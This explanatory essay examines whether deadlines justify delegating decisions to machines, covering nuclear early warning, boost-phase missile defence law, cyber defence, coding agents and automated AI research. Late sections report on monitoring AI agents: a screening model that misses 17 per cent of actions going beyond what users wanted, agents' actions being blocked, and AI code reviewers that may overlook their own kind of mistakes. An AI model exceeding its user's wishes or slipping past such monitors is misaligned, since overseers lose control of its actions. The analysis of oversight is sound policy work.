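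This deadline applies to only part of the arsenal. The president has to hurry to launch the roughly 400 missiles in silos before they are destroyed, because Russia knows where the silos are. American submarines at sea are very hard to find and could retaliate hours or days later. A government willing to lose its silos therefore doesn't need to decide quickly, and it has years to consider whether to accept that loss.

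A wrong launch would be a far worse mistake than a missed deadline, which also favours leaving the decision to a person. A wrong launch would start a war, while a missed deadline means losing some missiles in a war that has already begun.

Even rare false alarms would be intolerable if a machine launched automatically. Suppose a warning system has a 2 per cent chance each year of producing a convincing false alarm. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent.

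### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the bunker near Moscow that received the data, told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

Petrov later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and that he didn't trust the new satellite system. Ground radar also showed no missiles, though it was too early for that to settle the matter. He admitted that he had not been sure, and put the odds at about even. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engines.

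A programmer could have written a rule that five missiles are not a first strike, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand. Petrov could use what he knew about American strategy and the system's faults without anyone having planned for that situation.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything, though the story is often told as if he did. His job was to judge the warning and pass it on. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, doubts that a different report would have led to war, because Soviet leaders would probably have waited for other evidence. Petrov was on duty partly by luck, and he thought that some of his colleagues would have reported an attack.

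The United States had similar scares. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of one. They had only minutes, but they had a second source of information, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked.

Warning systems can gain time by accepting more false alarms. According to Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026), American doctrine for regional missile warning does this. This is reasonable if the warning sends people to shelters, but it would be reckless if the same warning launched a nuclear weapon.

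### Perimeter

Soviet leaders worried that a surprise attack might kill them before they could order retaliation. Their answer was Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which went on duty in 1985. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, and from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009). In their accounts, it worked roughly like this:

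1. In a crisis, the leadership activated the system.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shocks and radiation.
3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
4. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers gave the order, special rockets took off and broadcast launch commands to the surviving missiles.

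Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a version without the officers and rejected it. This is important evidence because they still built almost everything the automatic version would have needed.

It is less clear how much the officers could really have decided. They would have been underground, cut off from their superiors, with instructions for exactly this situation and little information beyond what the system gave them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had formal authority, but the sensors may have had most of the real authority. Nobody knows whether such a crew would have refused to launch.

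Yarynich defended Perimeter as a way to gain time. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. He would then have less reason to launch on a false alarm. Perimeter was meant to let a person decide more slowly, unlike the systems in the other cases, which took over a decision because time was short.

The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. The evidence that people are part of the system is much older, and outsiders cannot check whether Russia has kept them.

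The United States once had rockets that could broadcast launch orders too, but people had to give the orders. President Eisenhower had dealt with the risk of losing contact by authorising certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. Advance authorisation has its own dangers, but it shows that a president who may not be able to respond in time can delegate to people instead of a machine.

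### The case for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own automated response. They thought hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give orders. They considered other remedies, including stronger retaliatory forces and better warning, but proposed an AI system that would carry out responses chosen in advance.

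This is a deadline argument for what is, in form, a limited delegation. The president would set the response beforehand, much as a commander would in Devitt's advance directive. Its advocates also had a point about deterrence, since an enemy who expects to paralyse the president may be more tempted to attack.

Submarines already make retaliation likely, even if leaders take longer than a few minutes to respond. Software also might not solve the problem that worried Lowther and McGiffin. It could not respond to a stealthy missile that the sensors missed, and when the sensors did report a missile, it may be no better than a person at recognising a false alarm. It could not learn from real nuclear attacks on the United States, because there have been none.

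The Pentagon showed no enthusiasm. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of its AI centre, wanted the armed forces to use far more AI, but he said a month later that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would hold back.

### What the written limits cover

Since then, the American government has put its position in writing several times. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of executive policy, it promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

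In the defence law for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, Congress declared it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. (Both quotations are from the copy of the US Code on the website CustomsMobile.)

| Limit | What it covers | Legal force | Position in 2026 |
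|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Informing and carrying out the president's decision | Executive policy | Dates from the previous administration; the current one can replace it without Congress |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment by two countries | Not a treaty, and has no inspections |
| Defence law for fiscal 2025 | Weapons, checks that orders are genuine, and carrying out orders | Statement of policy in law | Congress would have to change it, but it says "should" and sets no penalty |
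| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | The decision to launch or detonate | Outright ban, if enacted | Approved in committee in June; still a bill in November |

The Senate draft is the strictest of the four. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would categorically prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. But in November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a spending bill, still cited the draft by its bill number, which suggests it had not yet become law.

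The committee left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. That omission could matter a great deal, because a president with six minutes chooses among a few prepared options and has no time to investigate the warning or the targets. If software shaped both, the president would still make the decision but might have little real authority over it. Only the 2022 review mentions informing the president, and that review is the easiest of these limits for an administration to drop.

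The commitments also give little detail on how to keep human control in practice. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) describes human launch authority as a broad political principle that governments still have to turn into operational safeguards. Requiring two independent kinds of sensor, for example, would protect against a repeat of 1983 better than another declaration that a human must decide.

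### Shooting at a missile as it rises

A president can wait before retaliating, but a defence that hits missiles in the boost phase, just after launch, has to act almost at once. This phase lasts about three to five minutes, while the engines are burning and the missile is easy to see.

Defenders want to strike a missile before it can release decoys along with its warheads, because stopping it is much harder after that. Interceptors on land, at sea or in the air generally can't reach the missile in time from a safe distance, according to *The "Golden Dome": Space-Based Interceptors and Their Implications* (2026), the abstract of a talk to physicists. That leaves interceptors in orbit. They move constantly relative to the ground, so a defence needs a great many to have a few in range at any moment.

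A human decision is possible in this window, but it requires more interceptors. Suppose that satellites need 45 seconds to detect and track a missile, and that an interceptor then travels at 4 kilometres per second. If the engines burn for B seconds and the decision takes t seconds, the interceptor can reach targets up to

4 × (B − 45 − t) kilometres

away. The area it covers grows with the square of that distance, so the number of interceptors needed grows as the distance shrinks.

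| Time taken to decide | Reach, 3-minute burn | Extra interceptors | Reach, 5-minute burn | Extra interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 540 km | – | 1,020 km | – |
| 10 seconds | 500 km | 17% | 980 km | 8% |
| 30 seconds | 420 km | 65% | 900 km | 28% |
| 1 minute | 300 km | 224% | 780 km | 71% |

These numbers are simplified, but they show that whether a human has time to decide depends partly on money. Allowing ten seconds is fairly cheap. Allowing a full minute would more than triple the size of the constellation needed against fast-burning missiles, which an enemy can build.

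### The 1987 law

In 1983 Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). At a Senate hearing in April 1984, officials acknowledged that a computer might have to decide to fire in the boost phase. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, replied that he himself had not.

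Critics feared that a computer error could start a war and doubted that the software would work. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress, concluded that producing dependable software would be a formidable challenge because nobody could test it realistically. It also found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) acknowledges this finding but disputes the critics' conclusions.

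On 4 December 1987 Congress passed its answer into law as section 224 of Public Law 100-180. It barred the federal government from funding or supporting command systems that could open fire on missiles in the boost or post-boost phase without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". (The post-boost phase is the period just after the main engines stop, when the missile releases its warheads.)

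Supporters of SDI could accept this rule. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that favoured the programme, also wanted people to decide whether to start the battle, but it expected machines to do most of the rest. It was enthusiastic about Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors that would each carry their own computer and find targets with little central guidance. A group of Pentagon advisers had estimated that a system with no coordination would need only 20 per cent more weapons than a perfectly coordinated one, because some would fire at the same target.

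The Heritage Foundation's division of labour resembles the one used for a ship's gun in automatic mode. A ship's crew may have hours to decide whether to switch the gun on, but the people in charge of SDI would have had to start the battle within a minute or two of the first launch.

The Clinton administration cancelled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993, before anyone had to find out whether that was practical.

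### Golden Dome

The idea returned in January 2025, when President Trump ordered a missile shield that would include space-based interceptors "capable of boost-phase intercept", as Aerospace America reports. The programme is now called Golden Dome. Its head, General Michael Guetlein, said in August 2026 that operators would be able to choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026). He expected them to choose more automation as a battle became too fast for humans.

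Golden Dome is meant to join Patriot, Aegis and other systems into one network, and Guetlein also said that without AI, people could not make sense of the volume of data involved.

Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense, told an online meeting of a missile defence advocacy group in August 2025 that there would be no person in or on the loop. She said the timelines allow only "distributed, decentralized and fully autonomous command and control", according to the transcript in Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors* (2025).

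Porter gave several reasons for autonomy, and only some are about deadlines. Against one or two missiles from a small country, she said, operators might have 20 minutes for each, which is plenty. Against a major power, they would face many missiles and decoys at once, which is partly a problem of volume. She also expected the enemy to jam communications, which would be a reason for autonomy even if the missiles were slow.

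Her most specific example concerns a hypersonic missile gliding towards a target in the Pacific. An interceptor gets its last outside update less than about seven seconds before it has to find the missile by itself. That is a good reason to let the interceptor steer itself, but it is already in flight by then, so the seven seconds do not show that nobody had time to approve the launch.

Others in the industry expect people to keep a larger role. An AI director at Booz Allen Hamilton, one of the companies building prototype interceptors, told Defense One (2025) that people could move from in the loop to on the loop and still supervise the firing. But they would have only seconds to object, so their supervision might have little effect.

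In September, Guetlein said that Golden Dome could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat grew. That leaves open who decides that the threat has grown, a question Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) raise in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*. They also ask what happens if an enemy learns what triggers the change. They support Golden Dome and accept that nobody can approve each shot in a large attack, but they want the government to write and rehearse the rules beforehand. They complain that its contracts have so far paid for sensors and interceptors but not for this work.

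Porter said the data should suit machines, whether or not people can understand it, and that no command centre would see the whole battle. The Senate's draft rules for autonomous weapons would require adequate monitoring data for controllers, a way to intervene, and records of how the system selected its targets. A system built entirely to Porter's description would have trouble meeting these rules, a further conflict that engineering may not resolve.

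### Does section 224 still apply?

Section 224 is probably still in force. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, in an edition that covers laws up to December 2024, summarise the section and list no repeal. The editors do record repeals of other missile defence provisions, several of them from that December. They also give an end date for a temporary ban on anti-satellite tests from the same period as section 224, but none for section 224 itself. The editors may have summarised the section instead of printing it in full because they thought it had little current use, but that would not repeal it.

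It is less clear what the law forbids. Suppose a commander switches Golden Dome to fully automated during a crisis, and it fires at a missile six hours later. The Pentagon could argue that the switch was the affirmative human decision the law requires. But the law concerns the decision to fire, and a commander who changes a setting before any missile appears has arguably not made that decision. The law also bans developing a system that would permit automatic fire, so a fully automated setting could break the law even if nobody ever used it. No court appears to have ruled on this.

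Section 224 also covers only the boost and post-boost phases, but the Space Force wants its interceptors to hit hypersonic gliders and missiles in mid-flight as well. The same interceptor could therefore legally fire by itself at a missile in mid-flight but need a person's decision to fire at one in the boost or post-boost phase. If the Pentagon develops fully automatic software for the later phases, extending it to the boost phase would take little extra work. Volokh would expect a first step to make a second more likely in this situation.

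### Restraint, or a system nobody built?

The limit on machine authority over nuclear launch has been tested. Warnings of attack came, some of them false, and both superpowers could have automated more than they did. The Soviet decision to keep officers in the Perimeter system is the best evidence of restraint, if the accounts are accurate.

However, this restraint suited the people who exercised it. Submarines made a slow response tolerable, and a leader who automated retaliation would have given up control over the most important decision he could make. Leaders therefore had a much stronger incentive to keep control of retaliation than a welfare agency has to keep its caseworkers. If submarines became easy to find, the pressure to respond within minutes would grow, and the limit would be harder to keep.

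Section 224 has hardly been tested. Congress gave up no existing capability in 1987. In 2017 it ordered the development of a space-based boost-phase defence, if money was available, with a possible live test in 2022. In 2026 the constellation "does not yet exist", according to *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026). Twelve companies are working on prototypes, and by August they had just finished the first of four stages, which covers design and component tests. Guetlein will not decide on production until he knows whether the interceptors are affordable.

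Golden Dome's space-based weapons may not be built. Novelly (2026), in *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, reports a general's appeal for money, and Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee have since proposed $9.4 billion. Waterman (2026), in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, cites an expected price of $1 trillion. For almost 40 years, expense and technical difficulty have done more than section 224 to keep computers from firing weapons in space.

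If the interceptors do get built, this limit will be under more pressure than the one on nuclear launch. Firing too late could mean losing a city, while a mistaken shot might destroy a rocket carrying a satellite. That could be very dangerous in a crisis, but it is not a nuclear strike, so the delegation rule supports machine authority much more strongly here than it does for nuclear launch.

As a compromise, an officer on duty could authorise the defence after the first launches, and the machines could then assign the interceptors. Allowing ten seconds for that decision would make the constellation in the earlier example 17 per cent larger, and the arrangement would probably satisfy section 224. But radar could not confirm an attack so early, so the officer would be relying on satellites alone, as Petrov's computers did, and would have far less time than Petrov had to doubt them. The officer's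 judgement would be more useful if the rules already excluded announced space launches and required several launches from known missile fields, and people have years to write those rules.

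## AI agents, cyber defence and AI research: is the speed argument being used now?

An AI agent that defends a network may have seconds to act, while one that writes code usually has hours and one that helps to design the next AI model has months. The same AI models increasingly do all three kinds of work, so people could easily extend a reason for trusting them with urgent decisions to decisions that are not urgent.

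### Seconds to block, days to repair

In January 2003 a worm called Slammer attacked computers running Microsoft's database software. The number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached about 90 per cent of vulnerable machines, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore and colleagues, 2003). No administrator could have decided in time which traffic to block. But Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier, and many administrators had not installed it.

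Cyber defence still includes both kinds of decision.

| Response | Typical time available | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Block traffic from a suspicious source | Seconds | Yes, and the block can expire by itself |
| Isolate an infected computer from the network | Seconds to minutes | Yes, by reconnecting it |
| Shut down a stolen account | Minutes to hours | Yes, though its owner cannot work meanwhile |
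| Choose, test and install a repair | Hours to weeks | Often, but a bad repair can crash the machine |
| Replace a product that keeps having flaws | Months | Only at great expense |

Speed is a good reason to automate the first two. If software wrongly isolates a laptop, its owner loses perhaps an hour's work, which is minor compared with letting an attack spread. Wrongly isolating a hospital's records server could delay treatment, so even though the attack spreads just as fast, a hospital might sensibly write an exception into the pre-authorised limits that leaves that decision to a person.

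AI systems can also write patches for software flaws. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, they worked without human help, though no hospital or bank depended on their patches. Ghanem reports that they found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and produced accepted patches for about two-thirds, at roughly $152 per task.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike treated a decision that could have waited as an urgent one, and sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. According to the company's own review, this type of update was meant to respond to new threats "at operational speed". Customers could delay other types of update but not this one, and CrowdStrike did not release it in stages. Because of a bug, the program that checked the file approved it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, too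 late to prevent the outage. Trying it on a small group of computers first would probably have revealed the fault within minutes. The company has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control.

### An argument that outgrows its limits

The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, ran an opinion article in May 2026 about human oversight at machine speed. Its writer says at the start that the argument covers only a specific class of decisions, in settings where the difference in speed between attackers and defenders determines the outcome, and is "not a blanket case for autonomy".

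The main evidence comes from the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between a software flaw's disclosure and the first observed attack that uses it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The clock's makers projected that it would fall below an hour later that year.

The writer applies the speed argument to patches rather than to blocking traffic, where it would fit best. AI tools can now propose a patch and send it to a person for review, and the writer argues that in some settings this review is "the step that ensures we lose".

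That might be true for some flaws, but the clock is weak evidence for it, because it stops at the first attack anywhere and most organisations have longer. Suppose attackers take a day on average to reach a particular company and are equally likely to arrive at any moment. If a review takes two hours, there is about an 8 per cent chance that they arrive before it is finished. If the average falls to one hour, the chance rises to 86 per cent. But software could block access to the vulnerable program within seconds, while a person reviews the patch. If that works for nine flaws in ten, the risk of a successful attack before the review ends falls to about 9 per cent. Automating this urgent, reversible step gives people time to review the patch, provided the company can manage without the program for two hours.

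Part of the problem with patches is volume rather than speed. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks of a project to secure important software. The bottleneck moved from finding flaws to fixing them, and more engineers would ease it.

The Cipher Brief article also describes an AI system that produces a list of targets during an operation and a reviewer who can do little more than look for obvious mistakes. The reviewer is limited partly by the quantity of intelligence and partly by a lack of time. The article's example is the Israeli system Lavender, where lack of time was often not the problem.

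The article's next example involves no time pressure. Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain American government computer systems, and hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter their changes. The escorts often did not understand what they were entering because they lacked the skill, so more time would not have helped much. By this point, the article is about empty approvals in general rather than the class of decisions it started with.

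The conclusion is more cautious. The writer wants different rules for reversible and irreversible actions, accepts slowing a system down as one way to make human supervision of it real, and warns against skipping tests because an adversary is moving fast. This falls well short of recommending that machines choose targets alone. But the writer also claims that full human control against an adversary at machine speed "guarantees we lose", and does not repeat the earlier limits. This is one opinion article, not a policy, but it clearly extends the speed argument from network defence to patches and then to lethal force within a few pages.

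### Letting a coding agent act without asking

By default, a coding agent usually asks before it changes a file or runs a command, which puts the user in the loop, but users can let it act without asking. In Anthropic's study of its agent Claude Code, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

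Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. However, the comparison is between different people, and those who kept using the agent may have been more trusting from the start.

Users might stop approving each action for several reasons, and none of them is that a person would decide too late:

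- **Waiting.** An agent that asks for permission while its user is at lunch does nothing for an hour. Automatic approval saves the hour, but the user could have made the same decision after lunch.
- **Fatigue.** Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. If it asked a question every three minutes, that would be 400 a week. Anthropic's engineers reported in March 2026 that users approved 93 per cent of requests, so such a user would refuse only about 28. It would be easy to stop reading them.
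- **Trust.** The agent may have done well so far, in which case users are relying on its accuracy.

The published figures do not separate these reasons well. If fatigue were the main reason, people should approve faster and refuse less as a session goes on. If the main reason were waiting, automatic approval should be most common among people who run several agents at once. The extra interruptions are some evidence for trust over fatigue, because people who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to step in. But users who no longer approve each action can object only by interrupting, which may also explain the increase.

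In March 2026 Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which a second model decides which of an agent's actions to allow. One reason it gave was that users were tired of approving actions. They were approving nearly every request, even though they had time to read them. In Anthropic's tests, the second model blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions by mistake and failed to block 17 per cent of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

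Software engineers who write rules for agents do not necessarily treat speed as a justification either. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) lists six criteria for deciding whether a task needs an agent, including whether the steps are unpredictable and whether people can limit the harm. None of the six is a deadline. An agent may still have to save time to justify its use. In the paper's example, an agent that helps to discharge hospital patients must cut delays by at least 20 per cent over 90 cases.

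The same agent hands the case to the doctor on call if it runs out of time, which makes sense because a patient can wait another hour. The F-16's ground-collision system does the reverse and takes over from the pilot at the deadline, because an aircraft cannot stop in the air.

### How much AI research machines now lead

AI research is the slowest of these kinds of work. Nobody has to choose an experiment within seconds, and nothing physical determines when a company must start training its next model.

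Yet machines are quickly taking over AI research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. The estimate, published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of the research. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that as AI moves from collaborating to leading, it makes more of the consequential decisions, such as what direction the research should take.

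About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time that month. The company screened each action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions across more than a billion decisions. At ten seconds per decision, human screening would have taken about 17,000 people working full time, so the volume of decisions is a strong argument for automated screening.

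OpenAI's results are more uneven. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

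Checking a training run is probably the closest thing to an urgent task here. If a run that costs $20,000 an hour crashes at 2 am and nobody notices until 8 am, the company wastes $120,000. But an engineer on a night shift could also notice the crash, so the reason for using an agent is cost.

When there is time to deliberate, the delegation rule depends only on whether the machine is more accurate than the person. Anthropic has tested this for decisions about what to do next in a research project. It took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. In a second set of 127 moments, at which the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions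 only about 20 per cent of the time. At those rates, the model would beat the researcher more than half the time only if at least 68 per cent of decisions resembled the first set. Researchers presumably choose badly less often than that, so this test does not support letting the model choose the direction by itself, although newer models may do better.

### Why companies delegate research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) gives several reasons for building an automated researcher. Such a researcher could make advanced AI cheaper, help solve alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and build defences against dangerous AI. OpenAI adds that these reasons do not necessarily mean it should let AI improve itself rapidly. For now, people set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

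Anthropic emphasises how much more work its staff can do with Claude. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that one person would have needed four years to do this. Four people might have done it in about a year, so the gain is mostly in the volume of work.

Volume does not explain everything, though, because adding researchers does not speed up experiments that must be done one after another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, with AI accounting for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on the analysis.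 In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers that individual researchers may be working about ten times as fast, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have achieved this.

Rivalry is another reason. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but fears that slowing down otherwise could let the least cautious ones catch up.

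Two other reasons go somewhat beyond rivalry and volume. One is that delay does harm even without competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. This is a serious reason to want faster research, but it does not mean that people are unable to make the decisions, and a badly chosen direction could also lead to deaths.

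The other reason is that safety research may fall behind. If AI systems are becoming more dangerous every month, machines may have to do some of that research. This resembles a deadline, though one that AI companies created and could extend by building more powerful systems more slowly. Amodei uses the same concern to argue for a slowdown, so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up.

### When review becomes the slow part

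Once machines do most of the work, human review takes up most of the remaining time. Suppose doing the work takes four-fifths of a project's time and reviewing it takes one-fifth. If agents do the work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 per cent as long as before, and review accounts for 71 per cent of that. Anyone who wants to go faster then has to shorten the review. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company.

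This is the law of stretched systems at work: no single review has become more urgent.

Claude now also reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged. Anthropic calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But people wrote much of the older code, and a model may be worse at spotting the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Suppose 10 per cent of changes contain a serious mistake and the reviewer generally misses 20 per cent of mistakes. If it is no more likely to miss the writer's mistakes than any others, 2 per cent of changes go out with a serious mistake. If it is three times as likely to miss them, the figure is 6 per cent. Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap between the mistakes the writer makes and those the reviewer misses, and stresses that researchers have so far measured it only for some combinations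 of tasks.

### Waiting on purpose

Some of the people who are speeding up AI research now want a way to slow it down. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means to pace automated AI development deliberately. The letter did not ask for a delay itself. By September it had 1,386 signatures, according to PyTorchKR's summary of Anthropic's measurements (2026).

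*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a "speed limit" on self-improvement among the five principles of the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

| Measure | Length | Who waits | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next one | Perhaps 60 to 90 days | Leading AI companies | Proposed law |
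| Wait before using a new leading model for research on capabilities | 14 days | Anthropic | Voluntary trial |
| Delay to the main training of the next model | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic | Under way |

Like a stock market circuit breaker, the proposed wait would create time to think where competition has removed it. Its length seems reasonable for that purpose. METR's study took 77 days, so outsiders could do something similar within a wait of 60 to 90 days but not within one of 14. The wait is also long by industry standards. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow by roughly 40 to 70 per cent in 60 to 90 days, and by 8 per cent in 14.

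Anthropic's delay to training is separate from these waits. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the six weeks. A large gap between the length of the delay and its effect is plausible, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue in the meantime.

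The group also thinks the wider plan is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

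An agreement would need a way to check that everyone had stopped. An exchange can halt all the traders on its own market, but nobody has that power over AI companies in several countries. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that anyone who secretly continued could take the lead.

Opponents suspect a different motive. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. The charge has some basis, because a company worth over a trillion dollars can afford audits and resident inspectors more easily than a new one can. But having to wait before using a much stronger model mainly affects companies that have one, and Anthropic has accepted some delay without a law. Whether the plan protects the leaders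 would depend largely on which companies it covered and who decided that a model was "much stronger".

That decision would need evidence that companies prefer to keep secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A regulator could examine such evidence in private, as METR did, but outsiders would have little way to check whether the wait had started when it should.
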